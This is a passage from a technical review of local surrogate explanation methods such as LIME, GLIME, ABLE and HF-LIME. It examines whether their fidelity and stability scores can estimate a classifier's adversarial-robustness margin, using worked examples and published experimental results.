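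Both papers fix this by sampling near the input. S-LIME draws equally weighted samples whose distance from the input is comparable to the chosen width. For tables, it uses a normal distribution centred on the input. For images, it fades each region slightly towards black instead of deleting it. Gaudel and colleagues show that if the score is differentiable and the number of features is not limited, the surrogate's weights approach the gradient as the width shrinks to zero. GLIME's binomial and Gaussian versions gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples.

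The margin formula uses the gradient, so this is an improvement for studying decision boundaries. However, a decision tree's output is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and a very local S-LIME explanation is uninformative. S-LIME does not work for text because a word cannot be faded slightly. For images, the gradient describes the effect of fading whole regions, not of changing individual pixels.

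### No neighbourhood suits every purpose

A linear surrogate cannot match a curved score everywhere. Wherever it is wrong, another line would fit better on a neighbourhood concentrated around that point. So no linear surrogate is the most accurate on every neighbourhood, which is a simple no-free-lunch result. In the parabola example, the wide and narrow kernels gave quite different slopes, and each surrogate was the best line for its own weighted samples.

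A fidelity score means little unless the neighbourhood is specified. For robustness, the relevant neighbourhood is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows, but OptiLIME's trade-off between fidelity and stability does not depend on that budget. In 2020 Garreau and von Luxburg considered finding a well-founded rule for choosing the neighbourhood an open problem, and *Green LIME* reported in 2025 that researchers were still discussing it.

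The choice of kernel width matters most near the decision boundary. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives a two-feature example in which one class lies between two regions of the other. LIME's weights were about the same at kernel widths of 1 and 2 well inside a region, but differed significantly near the boundary. The paper's own method gives similar weights at both widths, partly by choosing a smaller weight where the output changes quickly. That is reasonable if the goal is a stable explanation, but a margin calculated from the smaller weight would be too large.

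### Anchoring the surrogate to the prediction

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the prediction it is supposed to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) analyse this for inputs made up of yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1. They distinguish two kinds of error:

- The fidelity error is the average of ¼(surrogate − classifier)² over a neighbourhood.
- The relevance error covers only the points to which the surrogate gives the same output as the input. For a classifier that returns +1 or −1, it is the share of those points that the classifier puts in the other class.

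Suppose a lender approves an application only if income is high (z₁ = 1), debt is low (z₂ = 1) and the applicant has been in their job a long time (z₃ = 1). An applicant meets all three conditions and is approved. A surrogate may use only two terms, including the constant. The neighbourhood consists of all eight combinations of z₁, z₂ and z₃, weighted equally.

| Surrogate | Output for the applicant (correct value +1) | Fidelity error | Relevance error |
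|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 + 0.25z₁ | −0.5 | 0.094 | 0.75 |
| 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ | +1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The surrogate in the top row achieves the lowest fidelity error possible with two terms by predicting refusal for everyone, including the approved applicant. Its explanation amounts to "high income", but the lender refuses 75% of people with a high income.

The other surrogate is anchored, meaning that its output for the applicant equals the classifier's. It has the lowest fidelity error of all anchored surrogates with two terms. Its error is higher than the unanchored surrogate's, but the features it uses are a better guide to the decision.

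Koriche and colleagues prove that for an anchored surrogate with at most k terms,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k × fidelity error,

where c controls how tightly the neighbourhood is concentrated around the input. The proof is short. On the points that the relevance error covers, an anchored surrogate's output equals the classifier's output at the input, so both measures count the same errors there. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), so these points make up at least (1 + e^(−c))^(−k) of the neighbourhood. Errors on them must therefore show up in the overall average. With five terms, the factor is 4.8 at c = 1 and 1.3 at c = 3. Without anchoring, the argument fails at its first step. In the lender example the factor is 4, and 4 × 0.094 is only 0.375, half the actual relevance error of 0.75.

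They then tested LIME, set to five terms and 5,000 samples, on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each dataset. In all 160 cases, the surrogate's output at the input differed from the network's. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, it differed by more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. LIME's fidelity error was often lower than that of the best anchored surrogate found, but its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On a credit-approval dataset, the relevance errors were 0.043 for LIME and 0.007 for the anchored surrogate.

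Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size on four datasets and found that more data did not help LIME. Anchored surrogates fitted to 100 samples had a lower relevance error than LIME with 100,000. They designed their method to improve relevance, so some advantage is to be expected. The cause is clear, however, and comparing the surrogate's output with the classifier's at the input quickly reveals it.

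Anchoring limits the relevance error but does not eliminate it. On the *Nomao* dataset, the anchored surrogate still had a relevance error of 0.225. Even the credit-approval error of 0.007 means that the network gives a different decision for about 7 in every 1,000 points covered, and an attacker needs only one of these points.

### Checking a surrogate by sampling

The number of queries needed to check a surrogate depends on who is checking. Someone who can query the classifier at will can check the surrogate by drawing new points near the input and measuring the error there. Koriche and colleagues calculate how many samples guarantee that the measured fidelity error is close to the true one. With 100 features, five terms, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 2.9 million samples, although 1,000 to 5,000 were enough in their experiments.

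An outside auditor who sees only past decisions and their explanations has a harder task, because a local explanation applies only to cases near its input. With ten independent columns and four bins in each, only about one record in a million falls into the same cell as a given input. The auditor may therefore have no other record to check the explanation against, and this becomes more likely as explanations become more local.

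Even with unlimited access, random testing gives only statistical assurance. If 5,000 random points near an input show no serious error, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of such points have one. That may be good enough for an explanation, but it is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker does not choose points at random.

### Average error and the worst direction

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. For a linear score with weights w, the worst step of length r changes the score by r‖w‖₂, while a random step of that length typically changes it by r‖w‖₂/√3072, about 55 times less. Fewer than one random step in 50 million has a tenth of the worst step's effect or more.

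This does no harm when the score is linear, because a regression can work out the slope from small changes and extend the line, but it can be a problem when the score is nonlinear. For example, a score could equal 1 for every step of length r unless more than a tenth of the step lies along one direction u, then fall as that share grows, reaching −1 when the whole step is along u. If LIME drew 5,000 random steps of length r, the chance that any of them would score below 1 is less than 1 in 10,000. The surrogate would almost certainly be a constant 1, with no error on any sample and perfect anchoring. An attacker who knew the network's weights could still find u and change the prediction.

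High fidelity does not establish robustness, mainly because fidelity is an average over sampled points, whereas the margin depends on the single worst direction. In high dimensions, damaging directions can be so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the average.

A surrogate that explains an image using 50 regions has only 50 coefficients and a constant, so it cannot represent pixel-level directions. Suppose every region is a plain colour, and the score's weights are 0.01 for half of the pixels in each region and −0.01 for the other half. Greying out a region leaves the score unchanged because the effects cancel, so LIME correctly gives every region a weight of zero. But an attacker who moves each of the image's 3,072 values by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

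That example is extreme, but counting dimensions suggests that the problem is general. If the gradient had no relation to the regions, the 50 region-level directions would capture only about √(50/3072), or 13%, of its length, and a margin calculated from them would be roughly eight times too large. Real gradients probably have some relation to the regions, so the error may well be smaller, but its size can't be determined from a region-level surrogate.

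### What would turn a surrogate into a guarantee

To guarantee a margin, one needs a limit on the surrogate's error at every point within the budget, not just on average. A bound on curvature can provide this. Suppose the score f(x) is positive, and the surrogate has output a at the input and slope b. Then for every change δ of Euclidean length at most r,

f(x + δ) ≥ a − e₀ − (‖b‖₂ + e₁)·r − ½M·r².

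Here e₀ is the surrogate's error at the input, e₁ is the length of the difference between b and the true gradient, and M is the maximum curvature, which limits how fast the gradient can change within distance r. If the right-hand side is positive, no change of length r or less can alter the prediction. With the exact gradient and M = 2, this bound guarantees a margin of 0.086 for the parabola, just under the true value of 0.092.

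A single query gives the surrogate's error at the input. If M bounds the curvature, the gradient can be estimated by changing each feature in turn by a small amount h, which gives each partial derivative to within ½Mh. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes 3,073 queries, fewer than LIME's default number of samples for tabular data. The resulting list of 3,072 slopes would be too long to read as an explanation, but it would be much more useful for calculating the margin than 50 region weights.

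The difficult part is establishing M. No finite number of queries can do this, because the score might dip sharply between the tested points. A bound has to come from the classifier's internals or from an assumption. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, so their gradient jumps where two pieces meet and no finite M exists across the join. For these networks, the analysis instead needs a direct bound on how far the score departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the budget.

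The bound also has to be tight. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the input a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so the curvature term is about 1.5M. If the score at the input is 1, M must be below about 0.66 for the formula to guarantee anything at this budget, even with a slope of zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that their 2020 theorem could assume bounded curvature near the input instead of a linear score, as long as the kernel is not too wide. Their formula for LIME's weights would then apply to more realistic classifiers, but the weights would still be comparisons between bins. Training can also penalise curvature directly, but a small average penalty over the training points does not bound the curvature around a new input.

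## Experiments on fidelity near the decision boundary

A fidelity score depends on which test points the tester chooses and what they compare there. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no standard protocol. Several methods now have much higher reported fidelity than LIME near the decision boundary, but the improvement is partly real and partly a result of testing each method differently.

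### Fidelity scores that disagree

The simplest score is the share of test points that the surrogate and the classifier label the same way. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) uses this score for classification. Other experiments compare probabilities and report either the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical gap between the two outputs, or R², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the surrogate does worse than always predicting the average.

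These scores can rank two surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose half of the test points lie on each side of the boundary, and the classifier gives all points on a given side the same probability.

| Classifier's two outputs | Surrogate's two outputs | Same label | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 50% | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 100% | 0.39 | 0.37 |

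The top surrogate has an excellent RMSE, but it puts every point in the same class and so misses the decision boundary. The bottom surrogate locates the boundary but greatly underestimates the classifier's confidence.

It helps to report an explanation's fidelity to both the classifier's outputs and its decisions. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate score for each in its comparison of explanation methods on four healthcare datasets.

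CLEAR, a method from *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019), directly measures the distance to the boundary, which neither kind of score does. It finds the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision and calculates the change at which the regression predicts a flip. It then compares the two, as *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes. The loan applicant from the first section reaches the boundary if income falls by 1.5 and nothing else changes. A surrogate that predicted a flip after a fall of 1 would have an error of 0.5.

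LIME's fidelity on this much harder test was as low as 12%. CLEAR's regressions did significantly better, but many still misplaced the boundary by a large amount despite fitting the neighbourhood data well. This is probably the most relevant result of the group for studying robustness, because a margin calculated from a surrogate is only as accurate as the surrogate's placement of the boundary.

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, warn that local fidelity also depends heavily on how the test points are sampled. Their own version uses LIME's sampling, which they acknowledge favours methods like LIME that minimise the error on those points. They add two measures that avoid this problem. Local concordance, max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|), compares the surrogate with the classifier only at the input, after the explanation has been cut down to K features.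 Prescriptivity measures how well the explanation can be used to change the predicted class.

### Stability scores

At least three tests measure different aspects of stability: rerunning the method on the same input, altering the input slightly, and comparing the explanations of neighbouring records. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* calls the rerun score "stability" and the neighbour score "regularity". Both scores use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional.

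Another common score is the Jaccard index, the number of features that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in either. If two top-five lists share four features, the index is 4/6, or 0.67.

Cosine similarity is much less sensitive to differences between runs than the Jaccard index, because the largest weights dominate it. Suppose one run gives three features the weights 10, 1 and 0, and another gives them 10, 0 and 1. The cosine similarity is 0.99, but the Jaccard index of the top two features is only 1/3. So a method with a cosine similarity of 0.98 in one paper may be less stable than a method with a Jaccard index of 0.90 in another.

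High stability also does not show that an explanation is faithful. DLIME is a variant of LIME that replaces random sampling with clusters of real training records. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, it scored a perfect 1.000 for stability on all eight datasets, but its R² on images of handwritten digits was only 0.285.

### Sampling around the nearest boundary point

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, plotted LIME's implied decision boundaries alongside the classifier's real one. They trained a random forest on half-moons, a dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents. The boundary between the crescents bends, so a short stretch can run in a very different direction from the overall trend. They ran LIME with its default settings on three inputs and drew the line where each surrogate's output was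 0.5.

The three lines had similar slopes, although the slope of the real boundary differs from input to input. For one input, LIME's line sloped upwards where the nearest part of the boundary slopes downwards. LIME also matched the forest less well in small balls around the inputs than in large ones, although a local explanation should match better in the small ones.

Laugel and colleagues blame the sampling. Default LIME draws its samples from the whole data space, so features that matter everywhere hide features that matter only nearby. They compare these to the splits near the root of a decision tree and the splits near its leaves. Their alternative looks for the boundary first:

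1. Draw random points in a ball around the input, and enlarge the ball until a point gets a different label. They call this search growing spheres.
2. Take the closest point found with a different label.
3. Draw new points uniformly from a ball around that boundary point and ask the classifier to label them.
4. Fit the surrogate to those labels.

Centring the samples near the boundary supplies examples of both classes, which sampling around the input may not do.

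They compared this method with default LIME and with a version of LIME whose kernel width they tuned for each dataset. They scored each surrogate by its AUC on points drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. The AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other. Besides half-moons, they used four public datasets and random forests with 200 trees.

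| Dataset | Default LIME | LIME with tuned kernel | Boundary-centred surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

For the four public datasets, the test ball's radius was 5% of the distance from the input to the farthest record. For half-moons, the paper's text gives 20% but the table's caption gives 5%, so that row is harder to interpret.

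Tuning the kernel nearly closed the gap on half-moons, but on the other datasets the boundary-centred surrogate still scored 0.09 to 0.15 higher. All three methods were evaluated on the same test points, drawn from a ball centred on the input rather than on the boundary point where the new method samples. The results are good evidence that the location of the samples matters and that narrowing the kernel is usually a poor substitute for moving them.

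However, when calculated from scores, as is usual, the AUC depends only on how the surrogate ranks the points, so adding a constant to the surrogate does not change it. The AUC would therefore not reveal the wrong constant that inflated the margin in the earlier parabola example. It also requires both classes in the test ball, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that too small a radius may miss the boundary. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about the boundary's direction than about its distance, and provide little evidence about inputs far from it.

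Growing spheres needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it is widely applicable, but its random search finds the nearest boundary point less reliably as the number of features grows. If the boundary is flat and the search tries 10,000 random directions at each radius, it first hits the boundary at about 1.6 times the true margin with 30 features, and at about 14 times the margin with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. At that distance, the search may reach a quite different part of the boundary.

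### Pairs of points that bracket the boundary

*ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation), by Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), replaced the random search with adversarial attacks. The KDD data-mining conference accepted the paper for 2026. The method first creates 150 nearby points by adding random noise to the input. It shortens any noise vector longer than 0.2 to that length. Nearly all of them are longer, so almost every starting point is exactly 0.2 from the input, measured on standardised features.

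From each starting point, ABLE runs an attack to find a small change that alters the predicted class. It then runs a second attack from the result to find a small change that restores the original class. When there are more than two classes, the second attack must target the original class, because it might otherwise end in a third. The two end points lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to the labels of all the pairs.

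Khadka and colleagues tested four attacks: FGSM, PGD, a variant of DeepFool, and HopSkipJump, which needs no gradients. They trained three kinds of neural network on each of six tabular datasets and explained 100 test inputs per dataset. The comparison included LIME and its variants GLIME, USLIME and CALIME. USLIME prioritizes samples on which the classifier is uncertain, and CALIME generates samples consistent with estimated causal relationships between features.

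| Method | Mean R² | Mean Jaccard index, top five features | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE with DeepFool variant | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.4–1.4 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1–0.5 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52–65 |
| USLIME | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.1–0.4 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.2 |
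| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1–0.2 |

The largest gap was on Covertype, a dataset about forest types, where ABLE with PGD had an R² of 0.972 on a standard network and LIME had 0.026. Khadka and colleagues count 16 wins out of 18 for ABLE, but they use the best of its four versions each time. With PGD alone, ABLE wins 15, and all three losses are on TabNet, an architecture that selects features step by step. On the Adult income dataset with TabNet, LIME scored 0.946, ABLE with PGD 0.752 and the best version of ABLE 0.874. Khadka and colleagues suggest that small perturbations that change the predicted class may be hard to find for TabNet.

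### Different tests for different methods

The R² values in the table are not directly comparable. Khadka and colleagues scored ABLE on held-out points within 0.2 of the input, but scored each of the other methods on points from that method's own sampling procedure. By default, LIME samples from a much larger region, so its surrogate had to match the network over that region.

Changing the region alone can make a large difference to R². In the parabola example, narrowing LIME's kernel raised it from 0.64 to 0.97. That gain of 0.33 is nearly as large as the 0.40 difference between LIME and ABLE with PGD. ABLE may well be more accurate near the boundary, but this experiment can't show by how much.

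Khadka and colleagues tried radii from 0.2 to 1 for ABLE and chose 0.2 because it gave the highest R². The radius also determines where the test points lie, so a smaller one may make the test easier as well as improve the surrogate.

The high R² is also somewhat surprising. The logistic regression learns only from labels, so its training doesn't force its probabilities to match the network's. When an input is far from the boundary, the network's output may hardly vary within 0.2 of that input, so even a tiny error can make R² very low. Scoring every method on the same set of points, and reporting labels and probabilities separately, would show how much of the advantage is real.

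The stability comparison is fairer, because every method explains both an input and a slightly altered copy of it. ABLE's lead is small, with an index of 0.915 compared with LIME's 0.878. If no more than one of the top five features ever changed, these scores would mean that one changed for about a quarter of inputs with ABLE and just over a third with LIME. ABLE with HopSkipJump scored slightly below GLIME, although Khadka and colleagues write that all versions of ABLE were more stable than the other methods. Car Evaluation, one of the six datasets, has only six features, so any two top-five lists share at least four of them and the index cannot fall below 0.67.

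ABLE with FGSM runs almost as fast as LIME. Khadka and colleagues say it needs 300 queries, compared with the 5,000 samples LIME typically uses. But that figure counts only the points in the final fit, not the gradients the attack needs or its retries with a larger budget whenever it fails. HopSkipJump doesn't need gradients, but it takes longer and gives a lower R².

ABLE's attack may be more useful than its surrogate for studying robustness. ABLE includes the input itself among its starting points, so the distance from the input to its first adversarial point is an upper bound on the margin, and computing it requires no regression. The surrogate also describes which features shape the boundary locally.

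### Curved surrogates and the cost in readability

Moving the samples does not help a linear surrogate fit a boundary that bends within the sampled region. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* reported in 2020 that two tree-based surrogates matched classifiers better than LIME's weighted linear regression. Newer methods use splines and soft decision trees.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, proposed HF-LIME, which samples directly around the input and fits multivariate adaptive regression splines. These are sums of hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. They evaluated every method by its RMSE on 50,000 new points around the input.

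HF-LIME reduced LIME's error by 65% on average. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced it by 47%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the sampling, and the rest from HF-LIME's splines. The test points follow the same distribution as the training samples of HF-LIME and LEMON. This gives both methods an advantage over LIME, but the comparison between HF-LIME and LEMON is fair.

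The benefit of the splines also depends on the classifier. Across the 30 reported comparisons for each type of classifier, HF-LIME's error was on average 47% lower than LEMON's for random forests but only 23% lower for neural networks. LEMON was more accurate in two cases, both on neural networks. One was the breast cancer data at LIME's default kernel width, where LEMON's RMSE was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

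Shrestha and colleagues also describe HF-LIME as more stable, because its RMSE varies less from one input to another. On the diabetes data with a neural network, the standard deviation was 0.004, compared with 0.007 for LEMON and 0.044 for LIME. This shows that the quality of the fit is consistent, but not that two runs would give the same explanation.

They consider splines about as interpretable as a linear formula but did not test this with people. There is reason to doubt it, because HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all of a feature's hinges into a single number. Suppose the surrogate contains 2 × max(0, x − 3) + 2 × max(0, 3 − x). As x increases, the output falls by 2 per unit below x = 3 and rises by 2 per unit above it. Adding the coefficients gives 4, which is not the slope anywhere and hides the change in direction. An accurate explanation would have to show the threshold and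 both slopes, and explaining an interaction between two features would require even more detail.

NDT-LIME, from *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fits an ordinary decision tree to the samples, converts it into a small neural network with gradual splits, and fine-tunes that network. The classifier in the tests was a network with four hidden layers. On the five classification datasets, the average R² was 0.40 for a linear surrogate, 0.57 for an ordinary tree and 0.67 for NDT-LIME. The biggest gain over a linear surrogate was on California house prices, where R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960, but this is a regression task and has no decision boundary.

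The extra flexibility did not always help. On the Ames house-price data, the linear surrogate scored 0.865 and NDT-LIME scored 0.713. GLIME, which also uses a linear surrogate, beat NDT-LIME on both the Ames and breast cancer data. On handwritten digits, NDT-LIME raised R² from 0.243 to 0.577, but stability fell from 0.980 to 0.816. The paper presents the lower stability as a sign of expressive power that may help find a more faithful explanation. But a user who runs the method once cannot tell whether that run produced one of the better explanations.

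NDT-LIME uses the tanh function to soften the yes-or-no tests in a decision tree. At the setting used in the experiments, an input that passes a threshold by half a unit scores 0.46 before fine-tuning, where a full yes is 1. A user can still trace a path from root to leaf, but the path only approximates the surrogate, because the surrogate's output also depends on other branches.

A surrogate can be fitted to a smaller region instead of being made more complex. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes a three-way trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, in which a simple surrogate can be more accurate if it covers less. If the perturbation budget is small, sampling within it may help more than adding splines.

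### Inputs far from the boundary

Boundary-centred methods assume that the nearest stretch of boundary explains a prediction. Khadka and colleagues argue that this stretch has the most influence on the input. That is reasonable for a loan applicant who narrowly missed approval, but less obviously so for one whom the lender would approve under almost any circumstances.

The parabola classifier, with score x₂ − x₁², shows the difference. The input (2, 1) has a score of −3. Its nearest boundary point is about (1.17, 1.36), so the margin is 0.91. Suppose a linear surrogate fits the score on points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.3.

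| Centre of the ball | Surrogate | Output at the input (true value −3) | Implied margin (true value 0.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | x₂ − 4x₁ + 3.98 | −3.02 | 0.73 |
| The nearest boundary point | x₂ − 2.33x₁ + 1.34 | −2.33 | 0.92 |

Around the input, x₁ has four times as much influence as x₂, but at the boundary it has only 2.3 times as much. The input-centred surrogate better describes what moves the score at the input, and the boundary-centred one better estimates the margin. If the surrogates were fitted only to labels, the input-centred one would show no influence from either feature, because its whole ball lies in one class.

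Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* that local surrogate methods pursue different objectives and extract different information from the classifier, so their explanations are usually not comparable. If LIME and ABLE name different top features for the same input, both may be right, and a single fidelity ranking hides this.

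A further difficulty arises when an input has more than one nearest boundary point. The input (0, 2) lies inside the parabola and is equally close to the boundary at (1.22, 1.5) and (−1.22, 1.5). A method that picks one of these points will give either raising or lowering x₁ as the way to reach the boundary, and a tiny change to the input can reverse that direction.

Bracketing pairs may not solve this, because the surrogate can be badly wrong even when every pair brackets the boundary correctly. If half of ABLE's pairs landed on each side, the effects of x₁ would cancel, and a single straight line fitted to all of them would be roughly horizontal at x₂ = 1.5. Judging by that line, x₁ would seem irrelevant and the margin would seem to be 0.5, but the true margin is 1.32, nearly all of it along x₁. Checking whether the boundary points form separate clusters would reveal the problem.

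A boundary point alone also explains little. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs both examples that change the decision and an equation relating the features to the output. ABLE provides both, but its equation describes the classifier near the boundary. The farther the input is from the boundary, the more a reader needs to know that distance to interpret the weights.

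### Samples that could not exist

Default LIME can generate impossible records because it draws each column independently. Sampling closer to the input reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In ABLE's experiments, all 22 features of the Mushroom dataset were categorical, such as odour or cap colour. Khadka and colleagues describe preprocessing that can turn each category into a whole number and then standardises the result. Noise and attacks then change these numbers continuously, so a sample may have an odour halfway between two unrelated odours. ABLE with PGD had an R² of 0.975 on this dataset with a standard network, so the surrogate can accurately describe the network's output for mushrooms that cannot exist. With this coding, the margin also depends on the arbitrary order in which the categories were numbered.

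Wide kernels cause a different kind of unrealistic sample. At LIME's default width, HF-LIME's test points are typically 0.75n from the input, where n is the number of features. That distance is 24 for the breast cancer data, which has 32 features. If the features are standardised, two random records are only about 8 apart, so most test points are far outside the real data. LIME's RMSE there was 0.985 for a neural network, much worse than always predicting a probability of 0.5, which can never give an RMSE above 0.5. This result reflects the error of extrapolating a straight line far beyond the data more than it reflects fidelity near the boundary. The narrower widths in the same experiment are more informative, and HF-LIME still had a lower error than LIME at all of them on this dataset.

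A classifier can behave differently on unrealistic samples than on real records, so an explanation built from such samples can mislead an auditor.

Making the samples more realistic has had mixed results. CALIME had a higher mean R² than LIME in the ABLE experiments, but it was by far the least stable method and took nearly a minute or more per explanation. It also needs a reference dataset to estimate causal relationships. DLIME uses only real records and is perfectly stable, but its average R² on the five classification datasets was 0.42, hardly better than the 0.40 of ordinary LIME with a linear surrogate. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* evaluates a density-aware version of LIME designed mainly to improve stability.

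Whether the samples should be realistic depends on the surrogate's purpose. An auditor who wants to know how a lender treats actual applicants needs realistic samples. Someone testing an image classifier against attacks doesn't, because an attacker can submit any pixel values within the perturbation budget. Restricting the samples to natural images would exclude the inputs that matter most, such as patterns no camera would produce. Attackers have fewer options with tabular data because an application can't contain a fraction of a category. A margin measured through such impossible points may understate how hard the classifier is to fool.

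## Whether surrogate weights distinguish robust classifiers from fragile ones

A surrogate can be too inaccurate for calculating a margin and still be useful for comparing classifiers. If robust classifiers reliably had smaller or more evenly spread weights than fragile ones, someone could choose between two classifiers by comparing their explanations, without attacking either one. Researchers have found such differences in image classifiers and malware detectors. But which difference is associated with robustness depends on the kind of attack, and a score built from LIME weights barely changes from one classifier to the next.

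### The brittle-score

Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed rating a classifier by the average size of its LIME weights. For n inputs with d features each, their score is

brittle-score = (1/nd) × the sum over all n inputs of ‖LIME weights‖₁.

One approach treats LIME weights as an estimate of the classifier's gradient and scores the classifier by their size. Small changes to the input should hardly affect a robust classifier's output, so its gradient and LIME weights should be small. A lower score should then mean higher robust accuracy. Computing the score requires no labels, attacks or access to the classifier's internals.

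Their controlled test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a two-layer fully connected network and two convolutional networks, with three and five layers, each once normally and once on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. Across 1,000 images, the adversarially trained network had the lower score in all three pairs. Its explanations also looked sharper, with more of the image at zero weight.

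They then scored public networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 1,000 LIME samples per image. Each dataset included one ordinary network for comparison.

| Dataset | Networks | Images | Robust accuracy, lowest to highest | Brittle-score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 3,000 | 0% to 66.56% | 0.6028 to 0.5956 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 3,000 | 3.95% to 36.88% | 0.6073 to 0.5977 | 1.6% |
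| ImageNet | 4 | 100 | 0% to 38.14% | 0.74341 to 0.74309 | 0.04% |

On all three datasets, the score fell as robust accuracy increased, except that two CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies of 56.17% and 60.27% both scored 0.5960.

### What so small a spread can support

The consistent order is probably not luck. If the score had nothing to do with robustness, the chance of getting all three orders right would be about one in a million, counting the tie as correct. Without the ordinary networks, which are the easiest to tell apart, the chance would still be about one in 8,600. These odds assume the networks are a fair sample, but five robust CIFAR-10 networks are a small part of a leaderboard that now lists 98 at this budget.

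Using the score to choose between two particular networks is much harder. Vora and Samala give no error estimates, so we have to guess the noise. Suppose the average absolute weight varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 3,000 images, the standard error is about 0.0009, more than twice the gap between the two most robust CIFAR-10 networks. With 100 ImageNet images, the standard error is 0.005, while the gap between the two most robust networks is 0.00003. Scoring every network on the same images would cancel some of this noise, but on ImageNet it would have to cancel almost all of it. Taken alone, the correct order of four ImageNet networks would occur by chance one time in 24.

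The small spread also counts against the proposed explanation. For a linear score, the margin is the score divided by ‖w‖₁ when every feature can move. If LIME measured the gradient and nothing else changed, a 1.2% fall in the weights would widen the margin by about 1.2%, from 8/255 to about 8.1/255. So small a change cannot raise a network's robust accuracy from 0% to 66.56%. Either the LIME-based score reflects only a small part of what adversarial training does, or most of the score comes from something that all the networks share.

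The size of the scores suggests the second possibility. Suppose LIME fits probabilities, keeps each region of an image half the time and weights all samples equally. The squared weights then sum to at most 1, so with 50 regions the average absolute weight cannot exceed 1/√50, or about 0.14. Scores of 0.6 and 0.74 are well above that limit, which suggests a different output, representation or scale. If some step put every network's weights on a common scale, it would shrink the differences between networks.

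More fundamentally, the brittle-score ignores how far the input's score is from zero. The lender's score, 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2, has an average absolute weight of 1.67. Dividing the formula by ten reduces that to 0.167 but doesn't change any decision or margin. Gradient masking can also make the brittle-score misleading. If the lender returned only 1 or 0 and all of LIME's samples fell on the approval side, the weights would be zero and the brittle-score would be perfect.

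The practical advantage is also smaller than it seems. Vora and Samala point out that most attacks need the network's weights and the true labels. But some attacks need only the network's outputs, and the distance at which a prediction changes does not depend on the true label. The CIFAR-10 scores took 3 million queries per network. A tester could use the same 1,000 queries per image for an attack, and every success would prove that an adversarial example exists. The brittle-score might help flag a surprising difference between two versions of one network, but it cannot replace an attack.

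### Even weights and sparse attacks

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) examines how evenly attributions are spread rather than how large they are. The detectors in the study describe an app with more than a million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can safely add features, such as a permission the app never uses, but removing them may break the malware. The attacker therefore makes a few additions, each of which has its feature's full effect on the detector's output.

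In principle, a detector that relies on a few features is easy to fool in this way, because a few additions can outweigh them. Melis and colleagues used two measures of how evenly attributions are spread across features. The simpler one is ‖r‖₁ / (m × the largest |rᵢ|), where r is the list of attributions and m is its length. It is 1 for attributions of 2, 2 and 2, and 0.5 for 4, 1 and 1.

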